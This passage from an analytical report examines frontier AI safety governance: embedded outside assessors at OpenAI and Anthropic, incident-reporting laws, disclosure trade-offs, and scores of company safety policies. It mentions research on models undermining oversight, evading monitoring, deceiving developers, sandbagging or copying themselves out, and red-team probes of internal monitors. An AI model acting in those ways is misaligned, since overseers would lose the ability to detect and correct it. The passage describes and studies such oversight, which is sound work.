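|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff tell it |
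| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later the monitors | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee has said,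 Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce's pilot assessment at OpenAI will last only six weeks, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see at least one internal-only model, a large number of transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will report which ones it refused. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is the most damaging limit in any of these agreements, because outsiders have almost no other way to learn about those models. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will get the complete findings.

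Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes sharper criticism from Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

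Talking to staff helps assessors find rare misbehaviour in vast records. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model tried to evade monitoring in 5 of a million transcripts. Assessors who read 10,000 at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of them. If an engineer mentioned that the model had behaved oddly on one project, and all five were among that project's 20,000 transcripts, assessors who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 97% chance.

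For the same reason, finding a fault is much stronger evidence than finding none. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and discovered several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had done the same at OpenAI. Small teams with narrow access can find real faults, but if Apollo finds no attempts at subversion, that result will apply only to the OpenAI models, records and period it examined.

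Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove, which would make it clearer what a favourable report had established. It also warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. None of the published terms obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to stop a training run because an assessor objects.

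### How independent the assessors are

Outside evaluators depend less on developers' money than one might expect. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing and workspace. METR took no payment for a recent study at Anthropic, though it received free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need a developer's fees to survive.

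Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Better interpretability could make OpenAI's models safer, but a supplier whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers does little to help the public check the company.

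Personal ties are harder to avoid in a small field. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports exclude relatives, partners and housemates of its staff, and anyone with a financial interest in the company, but do not exclude friends of its staff.

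METR has rejected Anthropic's evidence and disputed its judgement about a threshold in published work, which counts against the suspicion that it simply approves what the company writes. The objection about power is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot compel it to do anything. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking regulators placing examiners inside large banks. However, a bank cannot remove those examiners, and the regulator can order changes. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and, as Gyges points out, could withdraw its access.

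### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the developer must justify them as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

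A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most qualifying incidents involve injury, death or catastrophic harm, but one category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty might therefore not cover a break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, even though other developers learned a great deal from that incident.

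The EU's code of practice puts more weight on reporting to the regulator. A company that signs the code's safety chapter gives the AI Office its framework and a detailed report on each covered model, and publishes summaries when needed to assess or reduce the risk. The first report of a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

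OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It does not have to update a report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the code counts the model as similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids work on a report that will soon be obsolete, but the planned release could be delayed.

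Under the code, developers should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what this means. They warn that evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous. A developer could satisfy a loose reading of the code with a test too short to find much.

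New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Members of the US Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### Openness and the danger of helping attackers

Some safety information directly helps criminals. If Osprey's developer announced that a partner's connection had no filter, misusers would go there the same day. Once the developer has closed the connection, the announcement does little harm and may help other companies find the same mistake. For faults the developer can repair, a delay is therefore better than a permanent redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The delay should have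 a fixed limit, because a company without a deadline can keep asking for more time. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often allow the maker about 90 days.

Much of the information outsiders need does not carry this risk. An attacker would gain little from knowing that Osprey scored 44% when the developer had promised to act at 43%, or that the filters covered 97% of traffic last spring. These figures may embarrass the developer, which is a reason to insist that it disclose them.

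Anthropic's policy tries to balance openness and secrecy by publishing a redacted report and giving reviewers the full one. METR's work on AI research was a hard test of this compromise. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to a threshold.

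Readers eventually learned about the uncertainty because METR had read the private version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

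METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real safety concern, since faster competitors would leave everyone less time to build safeguards. But a company would also want to hide such material for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

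The compromise therefore gives the public a second opinion that it cannot check. This is much better than the company's opinion alone, especially when the reviewer can say which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, as METR did. But METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached different conclusions. A second reviewer with the same access and no ties to the first would reduce dependence on one organisation's judgement.

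Giving reviewers full access also makes them targets for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having reviewers work on the company's premises and equipment reduces this risk, but also lets the company control what they see.

The other compromise is to publish summaries and give the details to governments, which is roughly what the EU does. Unlike METR, a regulator can demand missing evidence and punish false statements. But it needs enough skilled people to use what it receives. Anthropic's August report alone was 186 pages, according to Mowshowitz, and a regulator would have to read similar documents from every developer several times a year. If the regulator says nothing in public, outsiders cannot tell whether it checked the documents carefully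 or even read them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a way to disclose how rigorous a check was without revealing its confidential contents. It proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. A company could announce that an auditor had confirmed a claim at a given level, and readers would know roughly how thorough the audit was. Readers could not rely much on the label if the company could choose a lenient auditor, so someone other than the company would have to decide who may award it.

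## How company policies compare with the three categories

Most developers do not sort their mitigations into containment, deployment safeguards and assurance processes, so anyone comparing their policies first has to match the headings in one document to those in another.

### Four arrangements of the same measures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages of a model's life, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI combines four layers of protection and varies their emphasis by stage. It trains the model to behave as intended (alignment), limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach (security and sandboxing), blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for unusual behaviour. A model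 moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

Anthropic divides the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap into security, alignment, safeguards and policy, as Williams and Freund describe. The main chapters of the policy behind the roadmap, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), cover recommendations for the industry, the roadmap, risk reports and governance, rather than kinds of mitigation.

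Google DeepMind organizes its Frontier Safety Framework by type of danger. Version 3.0 had "critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, each marking the point where a model could cause severe harm without mitigations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* that a newer version adds tracked tiers below the critical levels for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The mitigations are easier to find in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which lists them under model training, safeguards during use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, AI control, and trusted access.

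METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies nine elements across the policies of twelve companies. Two of them, weight security and deployment mitigations, are kinds of protection. The other seven are capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of a model's abilities, the timing of tests, accountability, and updates to the policy.

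| Arrangement | Containment | Deployment safeguards | Assurance processes | Outside the three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stages and layers | Sandboxing, mainly during research | Blocking safeguards from internal use onwards; investigations after release | Alignment tests and a safety review before each new stage | Alignment training |
| Anthropic's roadmap | Security | Safeguards | Part of alignment | Policy, and the rest of alignment |
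| Google's Gemini 4 Argon report | AI control | Safeguards during use, account enforcement, trusted access | No separate heading, though Google checks for deliberate underperformance | Part of model training |
| METR's common elements | Model weight security | Deployment mitigations | None | Thresholds, halting conditions, testing, accountability, updates |

OpenAI arranges its safeguards by stage of development and use, so readers can see which ones apply before a model has customers. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it thinks alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. When staff begin to use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, and from then on it depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring than on isolation.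 Some containment measures stop applying at this stage, which a plain list of them would not show.

The stages are less helpful to a reader worried about theft. The headings concern what a model does and who uses it, but a thief can copy the weights at any stage.

Anthropic's roadmap shows what the company has not yet achieved. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it, which is weaker than a commitment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target dates of old goals, so readers can see whether the company moved a target. In April 2026, Anthropic counted the launch of its "moonshot" research projects as a completed goal and replaced it with more detailed ones. Outsiders could confirm that the projects had started, but not how much safer the weights were.

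Google's report is arranged by danger, so a reader studying biological weapons can find the threat model, the tests and the conclusion in one place. This arrangement makes it harder to judge a control that protects against several dangers. For example, the report's chapter on mitigations has no heading for weight security, which Google DeepMind's framework covers by attaching a security level to each capability threshold.

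METR's list is most useful for finding gaps. All twelve policies contain deployment mitigations, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven specify that tests should draw out a model's full capabilities. But the count doesn't show how thoroughly a policy covers each element. METR includes xAI among the eleven companies with model weight security, although xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". None of the nine elements is evidence that a dangerous model will behave safely, so a company's count would be no lower if it offered no such evidence.

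### Measures that fit several categories

Some measures are hard to place under any of these arrangements. A workable rule for the three-part scheme is to classify a measure by what it changes. If it changes who can access the model or what the model can reach, it is containment. If it changes what users can do with the model, it is a deployment safeguard. If it changes only what people know about the model, it is part of an assurance process.

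Under this rule, usage monitoring is a deployment safeguard when it leads to warnings and suspensions for customers, and monitoring of the developer's own agents is containment when it stops them from leaving a sandbox. The rule fails when one system looks for several kinds of problem. After a release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers, who can combine information from several accounts, to search for cyberattacks, biological misuse, distillation and misbehaviour by the model itself. The first two are ordinary misuse. Distillation is closer to theft, because it takes the model's abilities out of the company, and misbehaviour by the model may not be the customer's fault. The records can also be used as evidence in a safety case. A developer can reasonably list such a system under all three categories, but should not count it as three protections, because a single fault could disable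 all of them.

Confining an agent inside the company is containment because it limits what the model can reach. This definition fits OpenAI's research models well. They run behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function.

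The three categories work less well once employees use the model in their daily work. By default, OpenAI requires employees who use Codex, its coding tool, to have an automatic reviewer that assesses potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. The reviewer restricts the agent, but it does so by judging the harm of each action, much as a filter does for customers. OpenAI also applies the same classifiers for cyber and biological misuse to its staff as to the public. "Deployment" therefore has to include use by employees, or a filter on an unreleased model would not fit any category.

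Removing dangerous training data is harder to classify because it happens before there is anything to contain or deploy. The simplest rule is to classify it by the harm it addresses, so removing material on pathogens or hacking is a deployment safeguard. But unlike a filter on the product, it still has an effect if somebody steals the weights. It also lowers the model's capability, which is the risk indicator, so a developer can easily count it twice, once in the capability measurement and again as a safeguard.

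In the earlier worked example, the developer of Osprey, the hypothetical hacking model, could let through about 5% of misuse attempts and stay within its yearly risk limit of 1%. Suppose that removing attack code from the training data halves the chance that an unhindered attempt ends in catastrophe. The other safeguards could then let through about 10%. If the developer also credits the data removal with stopping half of all attempts, it will think the other safeguards can let through 20%, which would bring the yearly risk to about 2%, twice the limit. A developer can avoid this double counting by testing the model after the removal and counting as controls only the safeguards it adds afterwards.

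Releasing open weights is a decision rather than a mitigation, so the rule has to cover its effect on each category. A public release ends the developer's containment of the model and leaves only the deployment safeguards that a stranger cannot easily remove. The effect is less clear when a developer gives the weights to one hospital or one government laboratory, which may guard them well or badly. Public release may help assurance, because independent researchers can study the model without asking permission. But their findings apply to the version they studied, and anyone can train a copy further.

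Alignment training, which makes a model less inclined to cause harm, does not fit any of the three categories. It is not containment because it does not limit access to the model, it goes beyond deployment safeguards because it does more than restrict customers, and it is not an assurance process because it does not provide evidence of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both give alignment its own heading. Stelling and colleagues include it by describing assurance processes as safeguards against misalignment, but this blurs the difference between making a model safer and showing that it is safe.

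### Twelve policies against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues used the three categories to grade twelve company policies in December 2025, and later revised their analysis. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria taken from the framework by Campos and colleagues. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the point, 25% if it addressed the point partially, 50% if it did so moderately, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm promises. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them. The grades covered only the policies, not system cards or research papers.

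| Company | Risk treatment | Overall | Risk governance | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 34% | 49% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 33% | 35% | 32% | 28% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 18% | 25% | 7% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 20% | 12% | 22% | 21% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% | 17% | 18% |
| Amazon | 23% | 18% | 21% | 11% | 16% |
| Meta | 20% | 21% | 15% | 23% | 27% |
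| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| Cohere | 12% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 8% | 10% | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Median | 21% | 18% | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 54% | 75% | 47% | 39% |

The bottom row gives the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion. It would score 54% on risk treatment, while the actual companies range from 5% (xAI) to 41% (Anthropic), with a median of 21%. Most companies could therefore score much higher by adopting one another's provisions, though even the combined policy would earn only about half the available marks.

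| Part of risk treatment | Lowest to highest score | Highest scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 0% to 74% | Amazon |
| Deployment safeguards | 10% to 40% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Assurance processes | 0% to 30%, with a median of 6% | OpenAI |
| Monitoring of capabilities | 0% to 64% | Anthropic |
| Monitoring of safeguards | Up to 43%, with six companies at 10% or lower | Anthropic and OpenAI |
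| Sharing of evaluation results | 0% to 77% | Anthropic |
| Not interfering with outside findings | 0% for every company | None |

Amazon scored 74% for containment because it gave nearly three pages of detail, naming encryption standards and describing how it uses formal methods to verify some of its measures. Microsoft came next with 49%. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40% because they described their measures in detail for less dangerous models but only in outline, or not at all, for more dangerous ones. xAI and Naver scored 0%.

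These scores are for describing the containment measures. Stelling and colleagues separately graded whether each company had said what its containment should achieve, and the companies ranked differently. G42 scored 90% for wording that included state-sponsored attackers, and Google DeepMind scored 75% for citing RAND's security levels. OpenAI fell to 10%. Meta scored 75% on the aim but 10% on the measures. A reader needs both parts, because nobody can judge whether controls are sufficient without knowing which attackers they are meant to stop, and a stated aim doesn't show how the company will meet it.

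Scores for deployment safeguards are closer together because nearly every company listed some measures and none was precise about them. OpenAI scored highest for describing what its safeguards should achieve, earning 75% for setting separate aims for jailbreak resistance, usage monitoring and restricted access. But no company scored above 10% for setting a measurable threshold, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate, or above 25% for evidence that its safeguards were good enough. Meta promised to stress-test safeguards only on models it was not considering for external release, which leaves out the models that people outside the company would use.

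OpenAI scored 30% on assurance, mainly for listing properties that would make a misaligned model tolerable, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Its policy gave no way to measure these aims. Google DeepMind was the only company to acknowledge explicitly that assurance depends on assumptions, such as what a model is inclined to do, though it did not specify them for any particular process. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

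Companies were more willing to promise tests of their models than checks on their safeguards. Anthropic got full marks for setting the frequency of tests by both time and computing power, and Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven companies had almost nothing on how often they would test. Ten scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the company, such as more capable attackers, and nine scored that low on having a process to find new kinds of risk after release.

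Disclosure varied even more. Anthropic promised to share summaries of its evaluations with the public, its staff, its board and its oversight trust, and to notify the government when a model needed stronger protection. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression, so a company could stop an evaluator from reporting a serious fault and still comply with its own policy.

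### Why the scores differ

Stelling and colleagues think company policies did better on containment than on deployment safeguards because security teams can draw on established practice. A company describing its encryption or access control can follow existing standards, but no comparable standard defines how well a language model must resist a jailbreak. Amazon and Microsoft also run large cloud businesses and have long had to explain their security to customers, which probably helped them with containment.

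Assurance is still partly a research problem. In 2025, nobody had shown that a finished assurance process worked, so a low score may reflect a company's honesty about this as much as neglect. But Campos and colleagues also asked for credible plans, which do not require a finished method, and the best score for plans was 25%.

The median score for risk governance is 20%, though a policy combining the best provisions of all twelve would score 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, but Anthropic was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in any detail. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt existing governance methods, whereas risk analysis may need new ones.

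Specific promises also carry more legal risk because they are easier to break. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, so lawyers have reason to prefer "may" to "will". Smaller companies may feel less of this pressure. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. The larger developers might be able to learn from these companies, or the smaller ones may find it easy to publish strict rules for dangerous models because they don't expect to build one soon.

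Every company scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside findings. A lack of methods is unlikely to be the reason, since such a promise needs no research. G42 committed to yearly external audits, and Anthropic to roughly yearly checks of whether it had followed its procedures. Companies were evidently more willing to invite a reviewer than to give up control over what the reviewer could publish.

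### Weaker wording in later versions

xAI and Google DeepMind changed their policies while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and in both cases some commitments became weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to having external teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it "may notify" them.

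The draft also included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

Google DeepMind's changes were more varied:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
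| AI research threshold | Substantial acceleration, for example double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from historical rates |
| Cyber thresholds | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Safety cases | Red teaming and new threat models will lead to updates | Updates may follow if the company considers them necessary |
| Monitoring after release | Lists sources such as misuse incidents and continued testing | Refers generally to monitoring |
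| Risk compared with competitors | No provision | May help justify a deployment |
| Oversight | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

Some of these revisions may have been sensible. For instance, a doubling in the pace of research is hard to measure, as Anthropic found with its own threshold. A company can also simplify its public text while keeping or even strengthening its internal procedures. But unless the company lists its changes and explains them, outsiders cannot tell whether it has fixed a flaw or weakened its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it at least explained why, so others could dispute its reasoning.

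### Limits of the scores

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with strong security but a short policy would score badly, while a detailed policy would score well even if nobody followed it. Companies can do less or more than they wrote. xAI said it would share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. OpenAI scored 50% for its written commitment to halt development, which Stelling and colleagues found incomplete, yet it paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026.

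The criteria also reward having a process more than the quality of that process. A company can earn marks for a capability threshold set so high that no model would reach it, or for an audit by someone who lacks the expertise to find faults.

Stelling and colleagues wrote for SaferAI, which also produced the framework behind the criteria and helped G42 write its policy. G42 came third overall. They disclose SaferAI's involvement and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42 was scored generously. This doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. A company that organises its safety work differently may lose marks for leaving out something SaferAI considers essential, and some of the weights are matters of opinion.

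AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They attribute the difference to their narrow focus on policies, because Meta had written more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release.

Small differences in score mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's overall score. Three such changes would be enough to reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. Large gaps, such as the one between Amazon and xAI on containment, are more reliable because three pages of detail are easy to distinguish from one sentence.

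### Findings that later policies have overtaken

Anthropic's scores are the most out of date. They are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and the company has since replaced most of that structure. It no longer makes the commitment to pause for which it scored 50%. In other areas it would probably score higher now. Stelling and colleagues criticised Anthropic for promising an affirmative case for safety without a road map towards one, and it has since published a road map and several risk reports that set out such arguments.

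Google DeepMind's policy has also become more demanding since version 3.0, at least in two respects. The company lost marks for having a single threshold for most dangers, with no gradation below it. The tiers that Rijo describes add some gradation, and the same revision raised security to "level 2+" for three types of dangerous capability.

OpenAI still uses the 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising it. Several of the policy's gaps have already narrowed. OpenAI had not described the safeguards for a model at its Critical level, but had to describe them for cybersecurity when it placed Astra at that level in September. Its guidelines on safety cases for training are far more detailed than anything on assurance in the graded policy, although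 OpenAI calls them initial and expects them to change. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has also adopted a rule that lets any employee propose an incident for publication, with an internal safety group settling disagreements.

The finding that no company combined severity and probability in its risk tolerance now needs qualification. OpenAI says in its May 2026 governance framework that it estimates both for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also says it draws on external research and market analyses, which most companies had not mentioned in 2025. But estimating a risk does not set a limit on it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a maximum acceptable probability of severe harm.

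The 0% for not interfering with outside findings is also partly out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since given their embedded assessors limited rights to publish. These rights come from separate agreements that cover particular assessors and can end when the assessment ends. A promise in the policy would protect any outside evaluator.
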